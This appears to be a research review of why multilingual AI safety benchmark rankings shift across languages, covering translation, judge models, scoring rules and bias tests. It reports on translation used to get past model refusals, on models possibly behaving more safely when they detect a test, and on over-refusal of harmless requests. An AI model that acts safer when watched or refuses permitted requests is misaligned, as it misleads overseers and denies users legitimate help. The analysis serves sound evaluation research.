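Choi and colleagues checked whether language ability is linked to safety in the country tests of XL-SafetyBench, using scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multilingual exam questions, to measure language ability. A simple correlation would be misleading because some models are both more capable and safer in every language, and some languages are harder for every model. After double-centering, which removes each model's average and each language's average, the correlation is −0.03. There is almost no link between, for example, a model being better at Korean than expected and being safer in Korean than expected.

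Choi and colleagues conclude only that language ability does not fully account for the differences between countries. Their caution is reasonable because ten models and ten countries give at most 100 data points, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction. The ten models are among the strongest available, and none of the ten languages is as poorly resourced as Swahili or Javanese. Language ability may matter more for weaker models. CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, two small models built for French and Turkish, had very low attack success rates and scored close to chance on Global-MMLU.

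Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested answered less consistently in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English, so the same prompt more often produced both safe and unsafe answers. A simple ability score would miss this inconsistency, which makes a ranking based on one answer per prompt less reliable in those languages, even if the models understand every request.

### Do models refuse in the same way in every language?

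*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) traces refusal to one pattern in a model's internal activity. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Xinpeng Wang et al., 2026) extends the idea to other languages. If one mechanism produces refusals in all these languages, safety training in English should carry over to the others, at least in part. A model would then fail to refuse a harmful request in Swahili when the request activates that mechanism too weakly.

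Zhang and colleagues cite this work because their results also point to a shared mechanism, though across kinds of harm rather than across languages. Models that refused one kind of request tended to refuse the others. A single factor accounted for 73% of the variation in safety with ten answers per prompt, but only 24% with one answer, because random variation between answers hid the pattern. The factor comes from the models' answers alone, so it does not establish that they share one internal mechanism.

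A shared mechanism would explain why safety training transfers between languages. It would explain a change in the models' ranking only if it also responded to the same language differently in different models, for instance strongly to Bengali in Grok and weakly in GPT. The Stanford researchers could not check this because they reached all the models through online services that do not reveal internal activity. They name the structure of the refusal mechanism as one possible cause of the English result, along with tokenization, the mix of languages in the training data and the rewards used in training. They suggest repeating the work on open models, where researchers could compare the internal responses to a request in English and in Bengali.

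## How much of the reordering comes from the translation, the judge and the scoring rule?

Two models can swap places in a ranking even if neither behaves differently in the new language. A bad translation, an unreliable judge model or a different way of counting the same answers can each move scores by several points. The order changes only if the shift differs between models, and most checks of translations and judges do not test for that.

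### Faulty translations

Zhang and colleagues use an item response model that separates the difficulty of prompts from the robustness of models. They had native speakers rate 945 translated MultiJail prompts, and the raters found poor quality or notable faults in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language than in English, although severe mistranslations accounted for the outliers.

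Bad translations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason why prompts differ in difficulty between languages, but they could still reorder models. This analysis defines the extra difficulty as the same for every model, whereas a faulty prompt affects the order only if it changes some models' answers and not others'. If 11% of MultiJail's 315 prompts are faulty in some language, that is about 35 prompts, which is enough to matter because a model with an attack success rate of 5% fails on only about 16.

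Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined how translation errors affect model rankings, though on exam questions rather than safety. They had four language models mark the errors in machine translations of English school, science and general-knowledge questions into European languages. They then compared the answers of eight other models on 651 translated questions. An error lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points. When the researchers predicted each model's score without the errors, the resulting rankings were nearly identical to the observed ones, with a Spearman's rho of essentially 1.0.

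This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not correct the translations and test the models again. The prediction comes from a regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y^{EN} + C)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the translation contains an error, $S$ is 1 if the English original is flawed, $y^{EN}$ is 1 if the model solved the question in English, and $C$ adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model. The regression uses the same translation-error effect, $\beta_T$, for all eight models, so setting $T$ to zero gives every model the same boost on the same questions, which can hardly change their order. A regression with a separate $\beta_T$ for each model could have shown any reordering.

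The error labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.2 agreed most closely with professional translators, but its F1 score was only 0.55. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an annotator misses errors or marks errors that are not there.

Even if translation errors affect all models equally on exams, they may not on safety tests. A mistranslated exam question is harder for any model to answer correctly, whereas a mistranslated harmful request may become harmless, so that a helpful model answers it and a cautious one refuses, or may lose the particular words that make one model refuse. Scores are also often closer together on safety tests, so a few faulty prompts can determine which model ranks higher.

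The Korean results in ROK-FORTRESS suggest that such uneven effects occur. With the same translated prompts, some models' answers were much less harmful in Korean than in English, while others' hardly changed. If Lee and colleagues are right that some attack prompts lost their effect in translation, then translation caused part of the reordering.

An accurate translation can also produce an invalid prompt. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report on a joint test by government AI safety institutes, describes a Cantonese request about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* meant to test whether models help with copyright violations. The Canadian team evaluated the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Marking help as unsafe would penalise a model for assisting with something legal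 and favour a model that refuses whenever copyright comes up.

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the largest study by number of languages, provides the best evidence that translation does not explain all of the reordering. It tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Some language families carried more risk than others, and the pattern was broadly similar for all ten models. Migone acknowledges that degenerate translations, which have broken down into unusable text, could account for this shared pattern. But the risk each family carried also differed between models, and these differences remained statistically significant under every control in the study.

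*Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, provides similar evidence. It compares 30 models on identical scenarios in English and other languages. Under a prompt that stressed ethics, 14 models broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often and 12 did so equally often. If translation had simply made every scenario harder, those four models should not have behaved better in Hindi, although with so few the improvement could be chance.

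### When the judge changes with the language

Judge models can disagree more in one language than in another, and which judge scores higher can also change. In an August 2026 study, Mahmood and colleagues had six judge models score the work of AI agents on 55 software tasks, in eight languages and with three judging frameworks, for a total of 7,920 runs. In English, GPT-4o gave an average score 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did on a 100-point scale. In Spanish, its average was 11 points lower. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges reversed order in this way. GPT-4o gave the highest scores in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili.

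Four of the seven reversals involve GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Among the other five judges, three of the ten pairs reversed. Because all six judges scored the same work, the ranking shows which judges gave higher marks, not which were more accurate.

A judge's generosity need not affect a safety ranking. If one judge labels the answers of every model in Spanish, its leniency there is an advantage that they all share. What matters is whether it makes the same mistakes about each model. Let $p$ be a model's true attack success rate, $s$ the share of its harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of its safe answers that the judge wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

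$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for models A and B, the measured gap between them is $(s - f)(p_A - p_B)$. The judge shrinks the gap but keeps the order, as long as it flags harmful answers more often than safe ones. In the invented example below, the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers from both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 10.0% | 14.0% |
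| Measured, if the judge catches 80% of harmful answers from both | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Measured, if it catches 80% of A's and 50% of B's | 12.5% | 11.3% |

In the last row, B looks safer than A only because the judge misses more of its harmful answers.

The institutes' joint test shows how this could happen. Teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. They used a third model as the judge and compared its labels with those of human annotators. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on at most 5% of answers in the other four languages, which included English.

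The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted these answers, while the annotators did not. A model that habitually opens with a warning would therefore look safer than it is, while a blunter model would not. If the habit is more common in another language than in English, the judge's errors could reverse the models' ranking in that language but not in English.

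By the human labels, one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The judge was wrong, measured against those labels, on 18.9% of Japanese answers. Those errors could close the 11.4-point gap if they were concentrated on one model, but the order would stay the same if they were spread evenly.

The judge did worse on Japanese than on Swahili, even though Japanese has far more text to train on, so the amount of training data is a poor guide to how well a judge works. Vij and colleagues note that models tend to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite. All four are among the six languages with the most disagreement, but that may be a coincidence, partly because the languages were not all tested with the same prompts. The Cantonese test, for example, left out the jailbreak prompts, which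 caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them.

Human labels are also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But the institutes found that more than 80% of the differences in labels between English answers and their counterparts in other languages came from real differences in content, not annotator subjectivity.

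One remedy is to choose the judge separately for each language. In ROK-FORTRESS, the best panel of judge models differed between languages, and F1 scores ranged from 0.754 to 0.882. Using the best panel for each language should make individual labels more accurate, but any difference between a model's English and Korean scores could then come from the change of judge as well as the change of language. The ranking within each language is less affected, because the same panel scores all the models.

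### Translating the answers for the judge

Researchers can instead translate every answer into English before the judge reads it. This worked well in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which studied the downsides of safety training for users in different languages. Rerunning the judge on English translations of all the answers changed the study's measure of these downsides by at most 0.07 for any combination of language, model and benchmark, and by about zero on average. The two sets of judgments had a correlation of around 0.8 on individual answers, so quite a few labels changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

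*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a test with answers in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, in which a judge labelled both the original answer and a translation in 163 cases. The two labels agreed only 72.4% of the time, and the disagreements did not cancel out. The judge called 46.6% of the originals harmful and 57.1% of the translations. A difference of 10 points is larger than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard. It would not change the models' order if it applied equally to all of them, but 163 cases are too few to check each model separately.

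Another compromise is to give the judge the answer in its original language alongside the English version of the prompt, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) does. This gives the judge a clear version of the request even if the translated prompt is poor. But a mistranslation may make the request harmless, and the judge would then score a reasonable answer against an English prompt that the model never received.

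*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats judge-based attack success rates as unreliable in those languages. Instead of using a judge, it measures how likely a model is to produce standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. This method misses refusals in an unexpected language, such as a French reply to a Twi prompt. It could also introduce a new bias between models, because a model that refuses in its own way would score worse than one that uses the stock phrases.

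### Could the judge have caused the largest reversal?

The clearest reversal among translated prompts is in MSafeTemp. Olmo-3.1-32B is safer than Llama-3.3-70B on the English HarmBench requests but has the higher attack success rate in translation (13.7% against 5.3%). A change of judge cannot explain the reversal, because Neuwinger and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as the judge throughout.

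Uneven mistakes by that judge could produce the reordering, but they would have to be large. If the two models were equally safe in translation, and the judge caught all of Olmo's harmful answers and never flagged a safe one, it would have to miss 61% of Llama's harmful answers. If it instead labelled Llama's answers perfectly, it would have to flag about 9% of Olmo's safe answers as harmful. The institutes found error rates in that range for a different judge, but here nearly all the errors would have to fall on one model and in one direction. The error rates would have to be higher still if Olmo were actually the safer model in translation.

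The judge comes from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two safest models in the benchmark, so it may favour that model. A constant bias would help GPT-OSS-20B in every language, including English. It could explain that model's high rank, but not a reversal between Olmo and Llama, since neither belongs to the family.

Having native speakers check a few hundred answers from each of these two models would settle most of this. The sample should include answers the judge called safe as well as ones it called harmful, since only the answers it called safe can show how much harm it missed.

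### Can a formula correct the judges?

Mahmood and colleagues propose correcting judges' scores without human labels. They use double-centering to estimate the interaction between judge and language, then subtract it from each judge's scores. After the correction, all eight languages rank the six judges in the same order.

That agreement is automatic, because the order cannot change once the interaction is removed. A more informative test estimates the correction on some tasks and applies it to others. In that test, the average tau between languages rose from 0.650 to 0.902. This means the judges' leanings in each language are fairly consistent from task to task, but not that the corrected scores are right.

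The researchers tested the correction on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. With 100 pairs in each of seven languages, the combined verdict of five judges matched the human choice 68.7% of the time before the correction and 76.6% after it. This gain is hard to explain from the method as they describe it. The judges' corrections in each language add up to zero, so they should cancel out when the five scores are averaged and leave the combined verdict unchanged.

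The correction also leaves some errors in place. If all six judges mark Swahili answers 5 points too low, it misses the error because it only detects differences between judges. If one judge understands Swahili better than the others, the correction removes that real difference along with any bias. Mahmood and colleagues recommend the correction only for people who want a single ranking for all languages.

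Applying the method to the safety scores themselves would be a mistake. Subtracting the model-language interaction from a table of attack success rates would give every language the same model ranking, even if the models ranked differently across languages.

### One set of answers, several rankings

The ranking can depend on the formula that turns labels into a score, even when the translations and labels are flawless. Migone's study of 79 languages measures how often translation gets around a refusal. It counts a harmful answer in another language only if the model answered the same request safely in English, and the average rates on this measure ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone then calculated the rate from the same answers and labels using three schemes for conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes.

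Scoring models only on prompts they answered safely in English prevents a model that gives harmful help in every language from seeming to have a translation problem. But it also means that models are scored on different sets of prompts. If a model often fails in English, the rule excludes the prompts it failed on, which tend to be the hard ones. A safer model is still scored on those prompts and can fail on them in translation.

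The invented figures below show the effect for two models and 100 prompts. The last three rows each give the number of harmful answers to the translated prompts.

| Prompts counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in English | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Translated, all prompts | 24 of 100 (24%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |
| Translated, prompts that the same model answered safely in English | 20 of 95 (21%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
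| Translated, prompts that both models answered safely in English | 6 of 57 (11%) | 8 of 57 (14%) |

Model B has the lower rate when each model has its own list of prompts, and model A has the lower rate when they share a list. The difference comes from 38 prompts on which B failed in English and A did not. These prompts are on A's list but not on B's, and A fails on 14 of them in translation.

Both ways of counting are valid. The conditional rates measure how often translating a request would help an attacker when the model refuses it in English. The plain rate over all prompts is more useful for someone who writes only in Swahili, because the model's behaviour in English doesn't affect the answers that person gets. In the example, A is clearly safer for that user.

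Migone's result is good evidence that exact ranks on this measure are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the models at the top and bottom would trade places, because a change of rank can be small. Nine of ten models can change places with only five of the 45 model pairs reversed, and tau between the two rankings would still be 0.78.

### Measuring the drop from English

A simpler score, the increase in harmful answers from English to another language, favors models that are already unsafe in English. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the 79-language study, with ten models, 78 low-resource languages and about 210,000 answers. It sorts the models into four groups by the size of the increase. The models with the largest increase, 20 to 25 percentage points, had strong safety in English. Those with the smallest, under 6 points,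 had high rates of unsafe answers in every language. A ranking by the increase alone would put the group with the smallest increase first.

Welo Data sells multilingual testing, so it has an interest in showing that English results are misleading, but the same problem appears in MSafeTemp. On the HarmBench requests, Llama-3.3-70B would rank first of eight models by the change from English but fifth by its actual rate in translation.

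The treatment of refusals matters as well. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports the attack success rate alongside a harmful content rate, which counts only the answers that are not refusals:

$$ \text{harmful content rate} = \frac{N_{\text{harmful}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{refused}}}$$

Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 requests and gives harmful help on 15, while another refuses 20 and gives harmful help on 24. The first model is safer by attack success rate, the share of all requests that get harmful help (15% against 24%). It is much worse by harmful content rate, the share of non-refusals that are harmful (75% against 30%). A change of language that makes one model refuse more often can therefore reverse the ranking on one rate but not the other.

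### When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that attack success rates are often not comparable, even when they have the same name. For example, the number of attempts per prompt can change which model has the higher rate. Suppose model A always gives harmful help on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, A's rate is 10% and B's is 5%. If testers try each prompt ten times and count it as a success when any attempt works, A stays at 10% but B rises to about 40%.

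This rule could also produce a difference between languages, since Zhang and colleagues found that models answer less consistently in some low-resource languages. If one success in ten is enough, inconsistent answers raise the attack success rate, especially for the models whose answers vary most.

The argument matters most when the rates come from different benchmarks. A buyer might find one model's English rate in HarmBench and another model's Thai rate in ThaiSafetyBench, but the two figures would differ in prompts, judge and definition of harm as well as in language. Testers avoid most of these differences by giving all models the same prompts, judge, number of attempts and scoring rule in each language. They can also publish the individual labels so others can recalculate the ranking under a different rule. The scoring rule is the easiest possible cause of reordering to check, because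 checking it requires no new answers from the models.

### Do models notice a test more easily in English?

A model may also behave more safely when it detects a test. If it detects English tests more easily than Hindi ones, its English score will overstate its safety more than its Hindi score does. This would reorder models only if they differed in how well they detect tests in each language or in how much their behaviour changes as a result.

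*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines the question in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Earlier multilingual studies changed only the language, but this one also varies the signs that a prompt is a test. It uses 199 harmful English prompts, which Claude Opus translated into the five Indian languages, and another 200 parallel prompts per language to measure over-refusal. Native speakers checked a small sample of the translations for accuracy, fluency, cultural relevance and whether they kept the harmful intent.

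The design can distinguish a model that is less safe in Tamil under all conditions from one that is less safe in Tamil only because it fails to detect the test. It works better for large effects than small ones. For a model with an attack success rate near 10%, 199 prompts give a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference between two conditions if the answers are not paired by prompt. Pairing would narrow that margin, but it would still be hard to tell whether test awareness caused two closely matched models to swap ranks.

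## Can a model rank as safe because it misunderstands or refuses too much?

Models have ranked as safe for both reasons in recent benchmarks. A model that answers a harmful request with something irrelevant or incoherent gives no harmful help, so many benchmarks count the answer as safe. In XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues use a judge model to sort every answer into harmful help, this kind of non-engagement, or refusal by a model that recognised what the request was for. The benchmark includes 27 local models, three for each country except the US.

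Across the 27 models, attack success and non-engagement have a correlation of −0.81, partly because the three shares must add up to 100%. A model that fails to engage with 60% of the prompts, for example, cannot have an attack success rate above 40%. The shares themselves are more informative than the correlation. Seven local models have attack success rates below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant answers than refusals. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the attack success rate among engaged answers only.

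| Model and language | Attack success | Non-engagement | Refusal | Attack success, engaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Kumru-2B, Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 31.8% |
| Teuken-7B, German | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 38.6% |
| Param2-17B, Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 88.6% |
| SOLAR-100B, Korean | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 47.8% |
| Iberian-7B, Spanish | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
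| Sarvam-105B, Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35.3% |

Models built for different countries received different prompts, but Param2 and Sarvam-105B received the same 450 in Hindi. Param2 looks safer by 10 points, yet it refused only 14 of the prompts, while Sarvam-105B refused nearly two thirds. Param2 gave harmful help on 109 of the 123 prompts it engaged with.

Param2 would also rank as the fourth safest of 11 by attack success rate when compared with the ten leading models on the Hindi prompts, ahead of Grok 4.20 and all the GPT and Gemini models. Counting only answers that engage with the prompt drops it to ninth, ahead of only Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The leading models' rates barely change because they almost always engage.

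Misunderstanding is probably not the only cause of non-engagement. CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B score near chance on exam questions in their own languages, but SOLAR-100B gets 82% right in Korean and still failed to engage with a third of the prompts. Some models hit length limits or produced garbled text. Param2 is a reasoning model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so some of its answers may have been cut short. The judge may also have mislabelled some refusals as irrelevant. The people who checked the judge's labels marked answers only as safe or unsafe, so they did not test whether it could tell refusals from irrelevant answers.

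A model that is fluent in English but weak in Swahili could rise in a Swahili ranking for the same reason. Results from the local models don't show how often this happens, because each model was tested in one language. The effect is probably small among leading models, because removing answers that showed incomprehension changed Grok's rates by less than a point, even in low-resource languages.

### Refusing harmless requests

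Over-refusal is a problem even for models that understand every prompt. To measure it, Neuwinger and colleagues filled the templates behind MSafeTemp's harmful prompts with harmless details. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B tie on attack success but differ widely on over-refusal. The figures below are percentages averaged over languages. The last column covers harmless requests placed inside jailbreak wording.

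| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, HarmBench | Over-refusal, WildGuard | Over-refusal, jailbreak wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 56.0 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 26.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
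| Apertus-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 16.8 |

On HarmBench, safer models have a weak tendency to refuse more harmless requests (tau-b between the attack success and over-refusal rankings is −0.25). Qwen's over-refusal ranking depends on the style of the prompt. It has the second-lowest over-refusal on HarmBench, the sixth-lowest on WildGuard and the seventh-lowest with jailbreak wording. GPT-OSS has the highest over-refusal in all three.

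Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. In the extreme case, every HarmBench prompt that GPT-OSS refused could have a doubtful label, and Qwen would then have answered requests it should have refused. That is unlikely, but the true difference between the two models could be well below 28 points.

### Does over-refusal change with the language?

Lee and colleagues paired each harmful task in ROK-FORTRESS with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. Closed models refused 7.0% of the harmless prompts in English and 11.3% in Korean translation, while open models refused 4.6% and 5.9%. When the Korean prompts also used Korean names and institutions, closed models refused 14.7% and open models 7.9%, although these rates cover only the tasks that have a national setting.

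Much of the increase in closed models' refusals in Korean was indiscriminate. Translating the prompts into Korean raised these models' refusal rate by 4.7 points on harmful prompts and 4.3 points on harmless ones. Open models' rates rose by 3.3 and 1.3 points. A Korean-speaking buyer who chose a closed model because it refuses more harmful prompts would therefore have more harmless requests refused than an English-speaking buyer who made the same choice.

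Refusal rates miss answers that comply but leave useful things out. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, from August 2026, tries to measure this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers compared four open models with copies from which they had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. The safety gain in language $L$ is the difference in the share of unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts:

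$$\text{gain}_L = U_L(\text{copy}) - U_L(\text{original})$$

The safety cost is how often a judge model finds the copy more helpful on harmless prompts that look sensitive:

$$\text{cost}_L = P(\text{copy preferred to original} \mid L)$$

The table gives both measures in English and averaged over the other five languages. The costs for Qwen3 are without its reasoning mode.

| Model | Gain, English | Gain, other languages | Cost, English | Cost, other languages |
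|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 | 20.1 | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 | 59.2 | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 | 77.2 | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 69.5 | 57.4% | 47.1% |

If the two versions were equally helpful, the judge would prefer the copy with refusals removed about 50% of the time. It preferred Gemma's copy only 17.5% of the time, perhaps because removing refusals also damaged the copy. This rate is therefore a poor way to rank models, but a change between languages within one model is more meaningful. The rate is 19.3 points higher outside English for Gemma and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. On ordinary harmless instructions, these differences shrink to 6.2 and −0.1 points, so most of the increase comes from sensitive-looking prompts.

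The researchers conclude that people who use other languages consistently face a higher cost, which their averages clearly support for two of the four models. They also describe a "double penalty", where a language has both a lower gain and a higher cost than English. Their tables show this for nine of the 20 model-language combinations, and in six of those the gain is less than 3 points lower. They attribute Qwen3's lower cost outside English to safeguards failing to activate in those languages. But Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the English prompts and an average of 7.0% in the other languages, which is weak evidence of such a failure.

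### Two models that trade places

Over-refusal can reverse a ranking based on attack success, depending on how much each error matters. Let $w$ be the number of wrong refusals that are as bad as one harmful answer, and score each model by

$$\text{loss} = w \cdot \text{attack success} + \text{over-refusal}$$

With MSafeTemp's HarmBench figures, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B score as follows (lower is better).

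| Weight $w$ | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 33.8 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 35.8 | 45.2 |

GPT-OSS is safer than Gemma by attack success alone. When wrong refusals also count, Gemma ranks higher unless $w$, how many times as bad one harmful answer is as one wrong refusal, is above about 7.5. This assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If 99 of every 100 sensitive-looking requests were harmless, $w$ would have to be about 745 for GPT-OSS to rank higher.

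The same weight can also rank different models first in different languages. The next table covers the safety cost study's four original models. The first number is the attack success rate on MultiJail, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a set chosen to provoke wrong refusals. Qwen3's refusal figures were measured with its reasoning mode on.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
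|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9 / 10 | 12.7 / 10 | 16.2 / 19 | 15.2 / 14 | 12.7 / 11 | 8.9 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7 / 12 | 4.4 / 25 | 9.2 / 26 | 3.2 / 25 | 6.0 / 25 | 3.2 / 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7 / 17 | 3.5 / 22 | 7.9 / 16 | 7.0 / 14 | 10.2 / 9 | 6.7 / 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4 / 22 | 7.9 / 37 | 8.3 / 53 | 8.3 / 46 | 5.7 / 33 | 3.5 / 41 |

In all six languages, Gemma has a lower attack success rate than Llama, and Llama refuses fewer harmless prompts. But with $w$ set to 5, Gemma has the better combined score in English, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, while Llama has the better score in Chinese and Thai. The value of $w$ at which they tie ranges from 3.1 in Korean to 6.3 in Thai. These values are rough because each refusal rate is based on only 100 prompts, and the difference between the models' English attack success rates comes from just eight answers.

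### Which remedy works best?

Reporting both rates, with non-engagement listed separately, leaves out the least. Readers can then decide how much each rate matters, though they no longer get a single ranking. The researchers behind the safety cost measure recommend publishing it as well, because two models with similar refusal rates can lose different amounts of helpfulness. But it requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

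Counting only engaged answers would expose a model like Param2, but it does nothing about over-refusal. The plain attack success rate is a better measure of how much harm a model does today, since an incoherent answer helps nobody. Counting only engaged answers also scores each model on its own set of prompts, as do rates that count only the prompts a model answered safely in English. On the Korean prompts, SOLAR-100B's 13.6-point lead over EXAONE-236B disappears when only engaged answers count (47.8% against 47.3%), but in Choi and colleagues' separate test of cultural sensitivity, the local models ranked almost the same with or without irrelevant answers (rho = 0.998).

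A third option avoids weights by keeping only the models that no other model beats. One model beats another if it does at least as well on both attack success and over-refusal, and better on at least one. On MSafeTemp's HarmBench prompts, only Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B remain. Qwen beats GPT-OSS because they tie on attack success and Qwen refuses far less. Gemma remains because its over-refusal rate is 0.3 points below Qwen's, a difference too small to rely on.

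The models left on this list can also change with the language. In the six-language table, Qwen3-32B is the only model that another beats in English, because Qwen2.5 ties with it on attack success and refuses five fewer harmless prompts. No model beats Qwen3 in the other five languages, assuming that its attack success rates also come from its reasoning mode. A buyer who shortlisted models using the English results would have dropped Qwen3 because of a five-prompt difference.

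The method is also too lenient toward permissive models. On the WildGuard prompts, it keeps Olmo-3.1-32B because that model has the lowest over-refusal of the eight, even though its attack success rate is 10.7%. It would also keep a model that never refused anything, unless another model had zero over-refusal and gave fewer harmful answers. A limit on attack success would remove such models, but someone would have to choose the limit.

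## Do rankings on bias, flattery and dangerous capabilities behave the same way?

Rankings on bias and political leaning change with the language at least as much as rankings on harmful requests do. A ranking on flattery mostly holds except in languages the models can barely use. A ranking on cultural sensitivity is more stable than the same benchmark's ranking on attacks. The main reports on antisemitism in Persian and on help with weapons or cyberattacks don't provide rankings that can be compared across languages.

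### Stereotypes

Many bias tests measure whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a matching sentence that goes against the stereotype. Kumar, in *Lost in Translation* (2026), tested ten open models in this way on 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. If $\ell(s^+)$ and $\ell(s^-)$ are the average log-probabilities per token that a model gives the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions, its score on an item is

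$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)} + e^{\ell(s^-)}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference, and a higher score means it leans toward the stereotype. Every model scored higher in English than in any other language. The table shows how closely the model ranking in each other language matches the English ranking, based on the models' average scores.

| Language | Tau-b with English | Gap between highest and lowest model |
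|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.027 |
| French | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| Arabic | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| Chinese | −0.02 | 0.028 |
| Korean | −0.16 | 0.024 |
| Hindi | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Swahili | −0.27 | 0.037 |

Two unrelated rankings of ten models usually have a tau between about −0.5 and 0.5, so only the Spanish and French rankings clearly resemble the English one.

Much of this disagreement could be noise. Based on how much scores vary between items, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models is roughly 0.016, which is half the gap between the first and last models in English and equal to the whole gap in Hindi. Rewording the English items changed one model's average by 0.013, and neighbours in the English ranking are at most 0.008 apart, so a second English test could also reorder many of the models.

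Swahili has the widest spread of scores, and the language probably does matter there. OLMo-2 goes from the second-highest score in English (0.547) to the lowest in Swahili (0.491), while BLOOMZ goes from 0.534 in English to 0.528, the highest score in Swahili. The gap between them shifts by 0.050, which is too large to be noise. Because their order in English is still uncertain, this is good evidence that the change of language affects the two models differently, but not that it reverses their order.

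Kumar also compared scores item by item. A model's score on an English item correlated at only 0.23 with its score on the translation, compared with 0.48 for a reworded English version. For faithful translations, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.27. Rewording a translated item within the same language gave correlations of 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish, so unstable scores don't explain the low correlation with English, at least in those two languages.

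This weak link does not by itself reorder models. Within any one language, two models' scores on the same items correlate at 0.50 to 0.58, and translating an item shifts its score in partly the same way across models. Shifts that the models share don't change their order. But the weak link does mean that the English and Hindi tests measure partly different associations, so a model that ranks well in both may have avoided different stereotypes in each. Kumar warns against using the scores to choose between models.

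### Political leaning

The order of models on a political scale can change with the language, even though neither end of the scale is the safe one. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested five models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, four times each in English, Spanish and French. The table gives their average economic scores, where lower means further left.

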